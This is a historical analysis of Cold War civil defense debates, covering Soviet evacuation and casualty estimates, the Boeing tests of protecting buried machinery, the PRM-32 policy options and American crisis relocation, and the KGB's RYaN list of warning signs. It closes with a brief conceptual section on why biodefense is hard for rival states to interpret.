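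In one of the calculations OTA reviewed, a Soviet attack killed 35 percent of Americans if Soviet forces began from day-to-day alert and 50 percent if they had been brought to a higher alert first. If an American alert raised Soviet deaths in the same proportion, the 16.5 million in the worked example would become about 24 million. That is still far fewer than the 62.5 million who would die without an evacuation, so correcting the flaw weakens the alarming estimates but doesn't show that evacuation is useless. A president with more bombers and submarines ready could also attack more targets, or hold more weapons back to threaten the evacuees.

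Moscow also risked being attacked before the evacuation was complete. According to the PRM-32 summary, an American strike halfway through would kill 30 million more people than one after everyone had left. In the worked example, halving the share of people who have left adds 23 million deaths. The official figure may be higher because people crowded into stations or stuck on roads would be less protected than in their basements.

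OTA noted that Soviet leaders deciding whether to evacuate had to consider the economic disruption, the risk of provoking an American strike, and the chance that an attack would come so soon that leaving would kill more people than staying. They might therefore keep people at home even while planning to strike first.

As OTA pointed out, an American retaliation by definition follows a Soviet first strike, and a government that intends to strike has time to prepare. In the months beforehand, it could stock shelters, bring in the harvest and repeat civil defense lessons. Washington would see these steps, but they would be more ambiguous than an evacuation, and Americans could interpret them as protection against an attack. However, none of the quiet preparations OTA listed would save as many lives as evacuating the cities.

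In a secret 1965 article, which the CIA translated, Marshal Chuykov recommended secretly moving people who were not working out of the cities during the tense period before a war. It might be possible to move a small part of a city's population secretly, but the interagency table shows large reductions in casualties only when most people leave.

Even if an evacuation succeeded, the PRM-32 analysts doubted that a country could keep its city population in the countryside for more than about a month. Some analysts expected moving workers between temporary housing and their factories to cause inefficiency, low morale and eventually economic stagnation. A Soviet leader who emptied the cities to put pressure on Washington would have had a few weeks to get what he wanted before he had to bring people home or go to war.

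### What a 30-day count leaves out

The CIA's 1978 calculation counted only people killed or injured in the first month by prompt nuclear effects and early fallout. The 1986 update covered about six weeks but still excluded food shortages, the spread of disease and secondary damage. OTA expected millions more deaths, and perhaps tens of millions, in the months and years after an attack. It also concluded that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those analysts tried to quantify.

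The models also included only a Soviet strike and an American reply. OTA thought a longer war was more likely. Attacks repeated every few days would keep people in their shelters after food and water ran short, or hit them as they came out. The CIA also acknowledged that its casualty figures would be higher if the attack were spread over a longer time.

Some of the people counted as injured in the models would probably die later. In the 1977 table, 30 to 35 million Soviet citizens are injured but alive after an attack that follows two or three days of preparation. The CIA judged that Soviet civil defense medicine could not cope with the casualties of a large attack. The total casualties column may therefore be a better starting point than the deaths column for estimating how many people would be dead a year later.

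The CIA also thought that, with several weeks to prepare, the Soviet Union could probably feed the survivors just after an attack, though distributing the food would be a critical problem. With only a few hours to prepare, its chances of feeding them were poor. An attack near harvest time could also destroy a year's crop when reserves were low.

ACDA complained that PRM-32 neglected everything after the first 30 days. Huntington replied that the review did mention the later effects but could not describe them, because any judgment about them "has to be 90 percent conjecture". He expected ACDA to argue next that the survivors would envy the dead, and thought that was for the survivors to decide. His answer is a reason to save people even when nobody can predict their later lives, but it does not justify using the 30-day figures to judge which country would come out of a war stronger, because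 that depends on what happens after those 30 days.

Officials disagreed about whether more survivors would help a country recover. Some argued that a large surviving population would quickly use up stockpiles and overwhelm the remaining hospitals and factories. Others answered that people are a nation's most basic resource, and that most of those who lived through the first month would eventually return to useful work.

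## The dispute over protected factories and economic recovery

Evacuation would have left the factories behind, so those alarmed by Soviet civil defense also had to argue that enough industry could survive a nuclear war to support the survivors and restore the country's power. T. K. Jones, a Boeing manager who later joined the Reagan administration, made this argument most fully. His study appears in the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Defense Industrial Base* (1977), the record of a hearing that Senator Proxmire led in November 1976. Jones told the committee that during his three years working on the SALT talks for the Pentagon, he had thought recovery from a nuclear war was impossible, but that Soviet preparations had changed his mind.

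### How to protect a factory

Industrial dispersal means spreading factories out so that each warhead destroys less. Jones reported that over the previous decade the Soviet Union had put more than three-quarters of its new industry outside the large cities. He gave the example of two factories nearly two miles apart, each made up of small buildings almost a quarter of a mile from one another. He calculated that destroying such a site would take eight times as much explosive power per square foot of roof as destroying a modern American complex.

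Permanent hardening means constructing buildings to resist blast and fire. In 1969 Marshal Chuykov claimed that tested building techniques could reduce the effects of a nuclear attack by 80 to 90 percent at no great expense. Jones acknowledged that Americans did not know how widely Soviet builders used them. He could document only modest improvements. A. A. Gromov, the director of a Moscow ball bearing plant, had replaced a wooden fence with a masonry one, removed wooden cooling towers and dug wells to supply water for firefighting.

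Soviet planners also wanted factories to be able to shut down quickly, because a furnace or gas line left running could start a fire. In Hiroshima, fire damaged more machinery than the blast did.

In hasty hardening, workers grease their machines and bury them in earth or sandbags in the last days before an attack. A drawing from a Soviet factory exercise, which Jones reprinted, lists 180 sandbags and 58 hours of labor. The method costs very little in peacetime, and a satellite would have almost nothing to photograph until the digging began.

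### What Boeing tested

To find out whether the Soviet methods worked, Jones had John Potter, Boeing's facilities director, follow them. Potter used the Soviet manuals and Gromov's book to plan the protection of the company's plant at Auburn, Washington, one of the largest machine shops in the world.

An ordinary factory building suffers serious damage at a blast pressure of 2 to 5 pounds per square inch (psi) and collapses at about 10. Potter's team considered steel canopies over the machines, but light canopies protected only to about 10 psi, and those strong enough for 40 psi were too heavy and expensive. Covering the machines with earth would protect them from fire, falling debris and pressures of 40 to 80 psi. At higher pressures, ground shock would damage even massive machines.

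The team's solution was to set each machine on plastic foam, pack it in bags of metal shavings and cover it with soil. The shavings compress slightly under pressure, so the soil above forms an arch that carries the load around the machine. The engineers estimated that this would protect machines at pressures of 200 to 300 psi.

They began by driving a pickup truck onto a buried shoebox, and the box dented but did not flatten. They then buried a precision grinder for six weeks, and it needed only minor repairs. In August and October 1976 the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon office that studied nuclear effects, let them place equipment around two large explosions.

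| Explosion | Buried item | Pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tons | Chain hoists and vacuum pumps | 200 psi | Undamaged |
| 5 tons | Mechanical adding machines | 300 psi | Moving parts loosened, but they worked |
| 500 tons | Electrolytic grinder | 80 psi | Damage to sheet-metal guards |
| 500 tons | Large drill grinder | 200 psi | A dented lamp |
| 500 tons | Minibike | 600 psi | Bent fender and handlebars, but it started and ran |
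| 500 tons | Aluminum tubing, under too little soil | 600 psi | Destroyed |

Jones concluded from these results that protected machines could survive within a few hundred feet of a 40-kiloton explosion, or 2,000 feet from a one-megaton explosion.

The tests are good evidence that a buried machine can survive a strong blast, but weaker evidence about a real attack. Conventional explosives leave no fallout, and the pressure from a one-megaton weapon would last about ten times as long as in the larger test. Survival also depended heavily on careful burial. At 600 psi, the minibike still ran, but the tubing beside it was crushed for lack of soil. Tired workers burying thousands of machines in a few days would sometimes get the depth wrong.

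Burying machines also stops production, but Soviet plans required essential plants to keep running through the crisis. Jones thought Soviet industry could be ready in three days if most factories had plans, materials and trained staff. If they had none of these, he expected it to take four to six weeks of concerted national effort.

For the United States, Jones estimated that studies and company plans would cost $20 to $40 million. Preparing the country's factories to withstand 40 to 80 psi would cost another $200 to $300 million, and preparing them for 200 to 300 psi would cost $2.5 to $3 billion. These figures covered planning and supplies such as grease and plastic sheeting, but not carrying out the plans in a crisis. He scaled them up from one Boeing plant, assuming that the rest of American manufacturing would face similar costs relative to the value of its equipment.

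Some industries are harder to protect than a machine shop. Jones conceded that hardening a blast furnace might not be feasible and suggested storing the steel and firebrick to rebuild it. Proxmire said that federal programs usually cost ten times their first estimate and guessed the cost at $20 to $50 billion.

### What an attacker could change

An attacker who knew that the machines were buried could set each weapon to explode closer to the ground. This would sharply raise the pressure near the center while only slightly shrinking the area where ordinary buildings collapse. According to OTA, an attacker with accurate enough weapons could destroy even missile silos this way, and it was virtually impossible to harden a factory to survive a direct attack.

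The attacker could also use more weapons. In written answers to the committee, Jones estimated how many warheads it would take to destroy 90 percent of the machinery in a large factory area.

| American weapon | Unprotected machines | Earth cover | Shavings and earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current submarine missile warhead | 2 | 17 | 87 |
| Minuteman III warhead | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Bomb dropped by an aircraft over the target | 1 | 1 | 9 |

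The top row strongly supports Jones. The United States had about 5,000 submarine warheads, too few to use 17 of them, let alone 87, on every large plant. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's director of research, had said in February 1976 that these warheads could do little to a hardened plant except blow off its roof. The bottom row is less favorable to Jones, because bombs dropped from aircraft would be nearly as effective against earth-covered machines as against unprotected ones. The United States could therefore save its bombers for the most important factories, if they could get through Soviet air defenses.

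OTA thought hardening would matter most for plants built close together. One weapon could normally destroy them all, but if each were hardened, the attacker would have to use more or larger weapons or accept less damage to the minor plants, so hardening would mainly save the least important ones. ACDA dismissed the hardening of above-ground plants as "a futile exercise".

Jones replied that he had assumed American planners would know which factories the Soviet Union had hardened, and by how much, and would aim accordingly. When the committee asked about firing 2,500 submarine warheads at factories in the eleven largest Soviet cities, he estimated that they would destroy half of the productive capacity there. Those cities held about a fifth of Soviet industry, so the country would lose about 10 percent of its production.

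Jones conceded more when Proxmire asked what would happen if attacks came every week or month. He answered in writing that repeated attacks over many months or a few years "could probably deny industrial recovery". But he argued that the United States lacked the forces to carry them out, since it would need weapons, commanders and reconnaissance that could survive for years. His recovery estimates therefore assumed that the war ended after one large exchange.

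### What the Soviet Union had done

Jones's tests showed how Soviet factories could be protected, but not whether the country had protected them. In 1978 the CIA found little evidence that the Soviet Union had hardened its economic installations. The agency also reported that a tendency to build new plants inside or near old ones seemed to offset the program to disperse industry. It concluded that Soviet measures could not prevent massive industrial damage, though protecting workers, key equipment and supplies could help restore production.

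Jones had answered part of this objection in advance. He told the committee that the measures Americans could observe were surprisingly widespread, and that it would be illogical to assume the Soviet Union had neglected the ones they could not see, which were usually cheaper. This is a reasonable warning about hasty hardening, since empty sandbags in a storeroom would not appear in a photograph. But the photograph would look the same if the factory had no sandbags, so Jones was choosing the more threatening explanation without evidence for it.

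Dispersal is much easier to check because satellites can see new factories, and the evidence on it was against him. In the late 1970s OTA judged that Soviet industry seemed more concentrated than ever. Its main example was the Kama River truck plant, which was the size of Manhattan and produced about one-fifth of all Soviet motor vehicles. Planners had evidently preferred economies of scale to safety from attack. A Soviet civil defense textbook that OTA quotes also recommended spreading industry out mainly for economic growth and only secondarily for protection.

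Jones's three-quarters figure can be accurate even though the Kama plant was vulnerable. The plant was built around what had been a small town, so it would presumably count as industry outside the large cities, yet a few warheads on it could have crippled Soviet truck production. Jones's wider claim was also conditional. He said Soviet industry would need little last-minute protection if future factories were separated like those he had seen.

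Estimates of the total damage differed widely. PRM-32 put it at 70 to 90 percent of the targeted industry, while Jones expected the Soviet Union to lose 10 to 30 percent of its industrial capacity. Some of the difference arises because the percentages are of different totals. Jones complained that other analysts counted damage to a limited list of targets that made up only a small fraction of Soviet industry, whereas he measured damage against the whole. If the targets held a third of the country's capacity, for example, destroying 80 percent of them would remove about 27 percent of the total, which is within Jones's range.

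Both ways of counting can mislead. A high percentage of damage to the targets may mainly reflect the level of damage the analysts set out to achieve. Jones's percentage gives every unit of capacity equal weight, but a country that keeps most of its workshops may not be able to use them if it loses its refineries.

### Two to four years against twelve

Jones estimated that after a full-scale nuclear war the Soviet Union would need two to four years to return to its prewar level of national output, and the United States at least twelve. He drew on several American studies and on the recovery of Europe and Japan after 1945.

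The studies suggested that recovery depended more on workers than on machines. A country that lost half its work force and none of its equipment would need at least eight or nine years to recover, while losing half the equipment would delay recovery by about three years. Jones combined these findings with his own estimates of the losses, which were 5 to 10 million Soviet deaths, more than 100 million American deaths, and the destruction of half to three-quarters of American industry.

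Most of the difference between the two countries therefore came from Jones's assumption that Soviet cities would be empty and American cities full. He attributed the Soviet advantage first to the survival of skilled workers and second to the protection of industry. The sandbags mattered less to his forecast than the attention they received suggests. He assumed that the Soviet Union would protect 15 percent of its machinery to 200 psi or more and 50 percent to about 60 psi, and leave the other 35 percent unprotected.

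The historical comparison is also weak. Proxmire objected that nothing remotely like a full nuclear war had ever happened. Jones agreed that Hiroshima could not be the only guide and said he had therefore modeled the whole Soviet economy. But he still based his estimates of how quickly an economy recovers on countries that could trade with, or get help from, less damaged ones.

### From a protected lathe to a working economy

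The most detailed part of the Boeing study examined recovery in the area around Seattle, Tacoma and Everett. Jones reasoned that with 30 percent of its machinery working, most of the area's industry could match its normal output by running three shifts a day. Some production could restart within 4 to 12 weeks, depending on fallout, and reach half of maximum capacity in about a year. Workers would apply rust protection with paintbrushes and lift parts by hand until the cranes were running again.

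The machines would need electricity. Jones thought the United States had too many power plants, about 2,700, for an attacker to destroy them all, and noted that North Vietnam had repaired bombed plants in less than a year. Until the grid was restored, the Seattle area could draw on emergency generators, diesel ferries, locomotives and mothballed ships. He listed 205 such sources, which together could supply about 256 megawatts.

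These sources burn fuel, and every petroleum depot in the area stood beside a primary target. Jones acknowledged that recovery would require dispersing the fuel or storing it in hardened underground tanks. Without such stores, a region could dig out its lathes but have no power to run them. The Soviet Union would face the same problem, and OTA thought refineries and chemical plants might be impossible to protect.

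Jones expected transport to keep working, citing a detailed study that found no way to delay recovery by attacking the Soviet network. But OTA expected transport to decline as refining stopped and the army requisitioned fuel, and it warned that a collapse would cut factories off from their suppliers and customers.

Jones had a stronger case on skilled labor. Soviet factories were overstaffed, their machines were simpler to repair, and their managers hoarded materials and spare parts because deliveries were unreliable. These habits made the economy inefficient in peacetime but would help it improvise after an attack. OTA also noted that Soviet engineers had a reputation for improvising. But it expected many workers to be sick, injured, caring for others or drafted into the army, and many of the rest to be doing jobs they were not trained for.

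OTA thought production would fall before it rose, as factories used up their stocks and then closed until new supplies arrived. Machine tools that survived might lie under tons of rubble or in places too radioactive to enter. The government might not know where they were or be able to move them to a factory that could use them. If hungry people ate the seed grain, the next harvest would shrink too. OTA thought a failed recovery could kill as many Soviet citizens as the attack.

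OTA concluded that a large attack would end the Soviet Union's position of power for the rest of the century. This is firmer than its own reasoning supports, since it had called the course of the economy unpredictable. Its finding that there was no evidence that the Soviet economy would suffer less damage than the American one, or that the Soviet Union faced a lower risk of failing to rebuild, was more defensible.

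The committee asked Jones whether a Soviet bargaining advantage would matter much if recovery took years. He answered that leaders in a crisis would compare the deaths, the destroyed industry and the weapons each side would have left, and that an American president would be in a worse position than Soviet leaders had been in 1962. That would have required Soviet leaders to expect losses similar to those Jones calculated, but the simulation results Brezhnev saw in 1972 had put industrial losses far higher.

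## The American response, and how Moscow read it

The secret interagency study of Soviet civil defense became a political problem in Washington before it was finished. In October 1977 Huntington sent the president's national security adviser a newspaper story by Henry Bradsher as a sign that the leaks he expected had begun. He wrote in his National Security Council memorandum that the study's conclusions about what the program meant to Soviet leaders supported Bradsher's relaxed view, but that its figures for shelters, staff and evacuation would be "grist" for people alarmed by the program. He expected the figures to affect the debate over SALT. He also expected demands that Washington build civil defenses, since the United States had almost none. The White House had already ordered a review of American civil defense, PRM-32, which he thought had begun "just in time".

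### Whether to publish

The CIA had already tried once to publish an official account. In March 1977 its director, Stansfield Turner, circulated a draft of an unclassified paper among the intelligence agencies. Admiral Daniel Murphy relayed their objections to him in *Release of 'The Soviet Civil Defense Program' as Unclassified* (1977). State Department officials wanted to wait until Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had finished a trip to the Soviet Union. Others disliked publishing broad conclusions drawn from a quick analysis of fragmentary data, and feared that people would misuse the shelter statistics. When the agencies met on March 28, only a General Tighe and the Air Force objected, but by mid-April State's intelligence bureau was trying to get Vance to stop publication. Both State, which was the least alarmed about Soviet shelters, and Air Force intelligence, which was among the most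 alarmed, opposed releasing the paper that spring.

Senator John Culver had asked several times for a public version of the new interagency study. It had still not appeared in January 1978, when the head of the CIA's analysts sent Turner a second memorandum, *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1978). According to the memorandum, publication would add a professional assessment to a polemical debate and might reduce the incentive to leak the secret text. But reporters could pick out "2 billion dollars annually and 20 million casualties" and ignore the caveats. The CIA had also never published an unclassified assessment of Soviet capabilities for nuclear war, and one release might bring demands for others.

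The analysts also expected Soviet leaders to pay little attention to whether the figures were accurate and to ask why Washington had published them while the two governments were nearing a SALT agreement. Moscow would probably see the paper, which was meant to calm the American debate, as an effort to stake out a position before planned talks on civil defense. They saw only a small chance that the Soviets would take it as a sign of a major American shelter program and become more willing to negotiate limits, because Soviet leaders remembered how little support civil defense had won in the United States in the 1960s.

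Turner's staff disagreed about whether he should release the study. His public affairs assistant and the senior officers for the Soviet Union and for strategic programs opposed release, while the rest favored it. The head of the analysts leaned against it, complaining that the agency was "already much too much in the news." Turner published the study anyway in July 1978, a few weeks before the cabinet-level meeting on PRM-32.

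### Four policies and their price

The PRM-32 study offered four possible policies. Huntington listed the agencies he expected to support each.

| Policy | Reasoning | Expected support |
|---|---|---|
| Myth of civil defense | Protection would be ineffective and would not affect the strategic balance | ACDA |
| Insurance | A modest program is worth its cost in case deterrence fails | Office of Management and Budget; probably the State Department |
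| Equivalent survivability | Similar shares of leaders, people and economy should survive on each side | Joint Chiefs of Staff, the two civil defense agencies, Huntington's own staff; probably the CIA |
| Equivalent programs | The United States should largely copy the Soviet program | None |

Under the insurance policy, Washington would size its program the way a householder buys insurance, by weighing the likely damage, its probability and the price of cover. The study stated that such a program need not be related to the Soviet one. Equivalent survivability tied the American program to Soviet preparations, so if Moscow protected more of its people, Washington would have to respond. Huntington's staff had invented the concept, and he hoped the national security adviser would be "persuaded by its logic". The reasoning was that a wide gap in survival would weaken allies' confidence in American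 protection and might lead Soviet leaders, who thought defenses essential to deterrence, to doubt the American threat.

Supporters of the myth policy also planned to respond to Moscow, but with weapons. They would monitor the Soviet program and, if it improved, change American forces or targets to offset the improvement. Only the insurance policy did not depend on Soviet shelters.

Most agencies favored a program that would expand planning to evacuate American cities and improve protection for the government. It would cost $1,625 million over five years, against $700 million for continuing at the existing level. Huntington argued that it would cut the time needed to get ready from a year to one or two weeks, and pointed out that Moscow had not given a year's warning before building the Berlin Wall or sending missiles to Cuba. He also expected about 55 million more Americans to survive the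 immediate effects of a war in the mid-1980s. On those figures, the extra spending would come to about $17 per additional survivor.

That price was so low because the money would pay mainly for plans. The estimate assumed the evacuation would succeed, and Huntington stressed that it would do little good unless the receiving towns could house and feed people and shelter them from fallout for up to 30 days. ACDA thought the government didn't need to plan at all, because Americans would drive to the hills on their own, as they did on the Fourth of July weekend. Nobody recommended spending as much as the Soviet program would have cost in American prices, about $2 billion a year. Huntington thought the two programs that included large-scale shelter building were politically impossible, but he suggested studying one of them, which would add shelters to new buildings over 20 years.

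He also warned against approving a program without choosing a policy. The budget office could then cut the money more easily, and the new agency about to take over civil defense would follow its "natural tendencies" and put natural disasters first.

### Crisis relocation in the United States

In September 1978, President Carter signed Presidential Directive 41, which called for a civil defense program that would strengthen deterrence and stability, reduce the chance that Moscow could coerce the United States in a crisis, and include plans for relocating the population. Offensive forces would remain the main means of deterrence. Carter thus accepted the part of the alarmed group's case that held that civil defense affects the strategic balance, but spending did not rise to match.

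The new Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began work on April 1, 1979, combining preparation for natural disasters with preparation for war. It inherited a program that OTA described as effective only on paper, adding that "no one at all thinks that the United States has an effective civil defense." Surveyors had found more than enough fallout shelter space for every American, and the highways could carry large numbers of people out of the cities, as they did every holiday weekend. But the shelters' food and other supplies, bought in the early 1960s, had passed their shelf life, and the government planned to restock only in a crisis.

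President Reagan tried to turn the plans into a working system. In 1982 his administration proposed a seven-year, $4.2 billion program centered on crisis relocation, which meant evacuating cities before an attack. Roughly 150 million people would move from likely target areas to small towns and the countryside. The program would have cost nearly twice as much per year as the one Huntington had favored.

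Congress approved far less money than Reagan asked for. The plan had the same weaknesses American analysts had found in the Soviet one. It needed days of warning, good roads and towns able to receive several times their own population. It also depended on local officials, who in the United States could refuse. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, declined to plan an evacuation and sent residents a booklet arguing that preventing nuclear war was their only protection. Dozens of other local governments refused to take part. Some officials thought the plan could not work, and others thought taking part would make nuclear war seem acceptable. By the mid-1980s FEMA had stopped making crisis relocation the center of its program.

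T. K. Jones, by then a deputy under secretary of defense, had done the plan particular harm. The journalist Robert Scheer interviewed him for the Los Angeles Times, published his remarks in January 1982, and took the title of his book *With Enough Shovels* from them. Jones advised digging a hole, covering it with a couple of doors and piling three feet of dirt on top. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everybody's going to make it," he said. Senators called him to testify about his remarks.

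Jones's advice about doors and dirt agreed with his Boeing study, but his claim that "everybody" would survive went far beyond it, since he had estimated millions of Soviet deaths even with shelters and evacuation. Scheer also reported that Jones thought the United States could recover from a nuclear war in two to four years, far less than he had estimated in 1976. To readers who did not know the study, a senior Pentagon official seemed to be saying that people could survive a nuclear war in homemade shelters. American critics had similarly concluded from Soviet manuals that Moscow thought nuclear war was survivable.

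### What Soviet writers said about American shelters

Soviet writers treated American civil defense mostly with contempt. In a 1964 book edited by Marshal Grechko, Colonel General O. Tolstikov of the air force wrote that Americans had themselves spread a fear of nuclear war that made it hard to find people to staff the country's civil defense. He thought the Cuban missile crisis had shown that the American system was completely unable to do its job.

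Soviet officials described their program differently. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) found that Soviet citizens were taking their sixth compulsory civil defense course since 1955. Soviet writers who praised this training had reason to portray the American public as frightened and disorganized.

Soviet messages at home and abroad differed most sharply in 1978. In May a Soviet magazine for civil defense volunteers assured its readers that there was a defense against every weapon that existed or ever could. In November, after Carter's decision, Radio Moscow's World Service told English-speaking listeners that Washington was about to launch a five-year civil defense program, and that Americans would find safety in friendship with the Soviet Union, "not bomb shelters." Two weeks earlier the station had told Chinese listeners that their tunnels could never protect them.

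Foreign broadcasts are poor evidence of what Soviet officials believed, since they were meant to discourage the listeners' governments from building shelters. The CIA had predicted in January that Soviet propaganda would try to strengthen American resistance to civil defense. Still, neither the book nor the broadcast presented American shelters as preparation for a first strike. A Soviet analyst as suspicious as Team B could have argued that they were, using American documents that listed shelter space for the whole population and plans to evacuate the cities. In public, at least, Soviet writers instead called the shelters useless.

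### The KGB's list of warning signs

Soviet intelligence officers took American civilian preparations more seriously as a possible warning of attack. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that their main task was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. The operation to detect them became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The National Security Archive (2018) published his speech from Ukrainian archives, along with documents that support much of the earlier account by Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain.

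In February 1983, KGB headquarters sent its foreign stations an instruction that Gordievsky later published. It set 20 tasks, some immediate and others due in June or September. Officers were to find out where government leaders would go in wartime, locate civil defense shelters, check how much blood was held in blood banks, and watch church leaders and bankers. According to a CrimeReads extract from a book about Gordievsky, they were also to recruit agents inside civil defense organizations.

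Some of these tasks made little sense in Britain. The Nuclear Museum notes that the London station was to watch the price of blood at donor centers, although British donors were not paid. Gordievsky recalled that the London operation sometimes seemed closer to the Marx Brothers than to *Dr. Strangelove*.

Historians have had to treat the 1983 instruction with some caution because, as Schaefer, Jones and Fischer pointed out in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Gordievsky's book reproduced only the first page of the Russian original. But the Stasi, the East German security service, kept a translation of a much longer KGB list, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It confirms that civilian preparations were a regular part of the system, with civil defense as one of its five areas, alongside politics, the military, intelligence and the economy.

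The first sign in that area was increased activity by FEMA, and the KGB supplied the street addresses of the agency's headquarters and its New York and San Francisco offices. Other signs included clearing unneeded items out of shelters, refilling food and water reserves, releasing as many hospital patients as possible, vaccinating workers at important factories and closing the largest museums. The KGB also wanted to know about mass blood-donor campaigns, especially in suburbs and rural areas where evacuees and military hospitals might be. Its economic signs included maximum stocks of fuel and raw materials and the mass slaughter of livestock for storage.

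One of the KGB's civil defense tasks was to notice measures to care for the population "under conditions of a nuclear counterattack." A government that expected a Soviet first strike would take the same measures, such as collecting blood. By writing "counterattack," the KGB assumed that the West would strike first and that these measures were preparation for Soviet retaliation. American critics had reasoned the same way about Soviet evacuation and shelters.

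Team B inferred a long-term strategy from a program that had existed for decades, whereas the KGB looked mostly for sudden changes, such as a new donation campaign, an agency working through the night or an unexpected evacuation. A permanent shelter with old supplies would not have counted for much. Looking for sudden changes made sense for detecting an attack in the coming days or weeks. It also meant that a government could have large stockpiles without raising the alarm, as long as it did not start filling them during a crisis.

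Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thought that some of the signs, such as storing oil and slaughtering cattle, reflected how the Soviet side would prepare for war more than how the West would. Team B had accused American analysts of the same mirror-imaging. East Germany, meanwhile, was building bunkers for its own leaders and practicing their evacuation. Fischer also found no evidence that the KGB or the Stasi had ranked the signs or decided how many would amount to a warning.

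### What officers collected, and what leaders believed

The list shows what the KGB wanted to know. The reports that officers sent back are harder to judge. The monthly summaries available to historians begin in August 1986, after the worst tension had passed, and East Germany did not start collecting in earnest until 1985. By 1986 the Stasi reported that it could cover, to varying degrees, 226 of the 292 signs then on its list.

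The civil defense items in these summaries are mostly ordinary. The KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), which covers September of that year, recorded siren tests in French and West German cities and evacuation drills near Canadian nuclear power plants. It also reported that the United States had to destroy about 5 percent of its blood reserves because of hepatitis and had bought blood in the Netherlands. The KGB's October summary listed an evacuation drill around the Indian Point power plant in New York State, drinking water reserves in West Germany and Austria, Swiss stocks of fuel and food, and exercises for air and train disasters.

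The Chernobyl reactor had exploded that April, so much of this activity was probably unrelated to nuclear war. In Canada, West Germany and the United States, the same officials prepared for reactor accidents and for attacks, and a siren test could serve both purposes. The September summary gave the medical reason for the American blood purchases and did not treat them as cause for alarm. In August 1987 the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1987) linked activity resembling preparations for an attack to tensions in the Persian Gulf. By May 1988 the KGB (1988) judged Western activity "essentially of ordinary character."

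The system could still have produced false alarms in its first years. Gordievsky said officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it, and that these reports then alarmed headquarters, which asked for more. In August 1984 the KGB's deputy head of foreign intelligence told Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, that the signs needed to be more precise and that the services must avoid being deceived. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. His officers found the work a burdensome waste of time, according to Schaefer and colleagues.

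Soviet leaders held different views of how likely an American attack was. Andropov told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but did not want to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said, but added that he might be wrong. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later said that none of the Soviet leaders he had served, with the probable exception of Andropov, believed an attack could come at any moment. In May 1983 Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Politburo that Washington would not dare use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that its allies would resist a first strike. Six months later Defense Minister Ustinov said publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for aggression.

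Soviet fear could be real even if leaders also used it politically. The CIA (1997) concluded in a study of the war scare that memories of the German attack of 1941 influenced RYaN, and that the Kremlin also exploited the scare at home. None of the leaders' statements mentions American shelters or blood banks. The closest is Andropov's complaint to the Warsaw Pact in January 1983 about American doctrines of "limited" nuclear war and claims that a country could survive and win a long one. Some of that American talk about survival had come from officials trying to match what they thought Moscow believed.

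### Whether it was a spiral

In a spiral, each side's protective measures lead the other to add its own. The American response clearly began this way. Soviet civil defense prompted PRM-32, and its supporters at the Pentagon and the White House wanted to judge American protection by the Soviet level. But Congress and local officials stopped most of what would have followed.

Moscow does not seem to have reacted either. By 1986 the CIA and its partners, with limited reporting, had found no new Soviet civil defense measures in response. They thought Moscow had recognized that further spending would bring diminishing returns. They did see it paying more attention to mobilization, rural civil defense units and its allies' programs. These changes might have been a quiet response, but the analysts linked the interest in mobilization to coordination problems that the chief of the General Staff had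 raised.

The timing is also evidence against a race in shelters. Andropov announced the intelligence operation in May 1981, before Reagan's relocation plan existed and when American civil defense was still weak. Soviet officials had more reason to worry about the American missiles due in Western Europe, which Andropov thought could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes. Those missiles and the Soviet ones aimed at Western Europe fit the pattern of action and reaction much better than shelters do.

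The danger that Moscow would misread American civil defense was greater in a crisis than during yearly budgeting. KGB headquarters told its stations that early warning would give the Soviet Union more time for "retaliatory measures", which the National Security Archive interprets as a preemptive strike. Headquarters asked them to report signs such as preparing roads for mass evacuation, moving transport out of likely target areas and partly carrying out plans to evacuate civilians. If Congress had funded Reagan's plan, the plan would have required American officials to do all of these things when Soviet officers were watching most closely.

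## AI-enabled biodefense and the suspicion of biological war

The KGB's 1984 list of warning signs included vaccinating workers at important factories. Vaccines don't protect against a nuclear explosion, but the KGB may have supposed that Western officials expected epidemics after an attack. A vaccination campaign could also mean that a government planned to spread a disease and wanted to protect its own people first. Biodefense covers detection, vaccines, treatments and protective measures against natural or deliberately spread disease, and much of it would be as useful to an attacker as to a victim.

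### Why a vaccine is harder to interpret than a shelter

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026), a Harvard study led by a former White House homeland security adviser, gives two reasons why states able to make biological weapons have mostly held back. One is the disgust that such weapons provoke. The other is blowback, the danger that a contagious disease will return to the country that released it. If a government can immunize its own people, only the disgust still restrains it. American critics reasoned the same way about Soviet shelters in the 1970s.

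A vaccine threatens a nuclear-armed rival less than a shelter does, because the vaccinated country's cities are still exposed to missiles. A country that suffered a biological attack could still retaliate if it knew who was responsible. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues stress that the victim might take a long time to identify the attacker, or might never convince other governments. A suspicious government would therefore worry most about an attack that nobody could trace.

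In other respects biodefense is more ambiguous than civil defense. A blast shelter is useful against any bomb, but most vaccines work against one disease, so a rival can ask why a government chose that one. The United States keeps enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although the disease was eradicated by 1980. The precaution makes sense because the Soviet Union made weapons from smallpox, but a Russian officer who denied or had forgotten that history might find it sinister.

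Biodefense research can also be hard to tell apart from weapons research. Boeing's engineers could test whether buried machines would survive an explosion without designing a bomb. But vaccine researchers need the organism that causes the disease, and researchers studying what an enemy might do sometimes have to make the same biological agents the enemy would.

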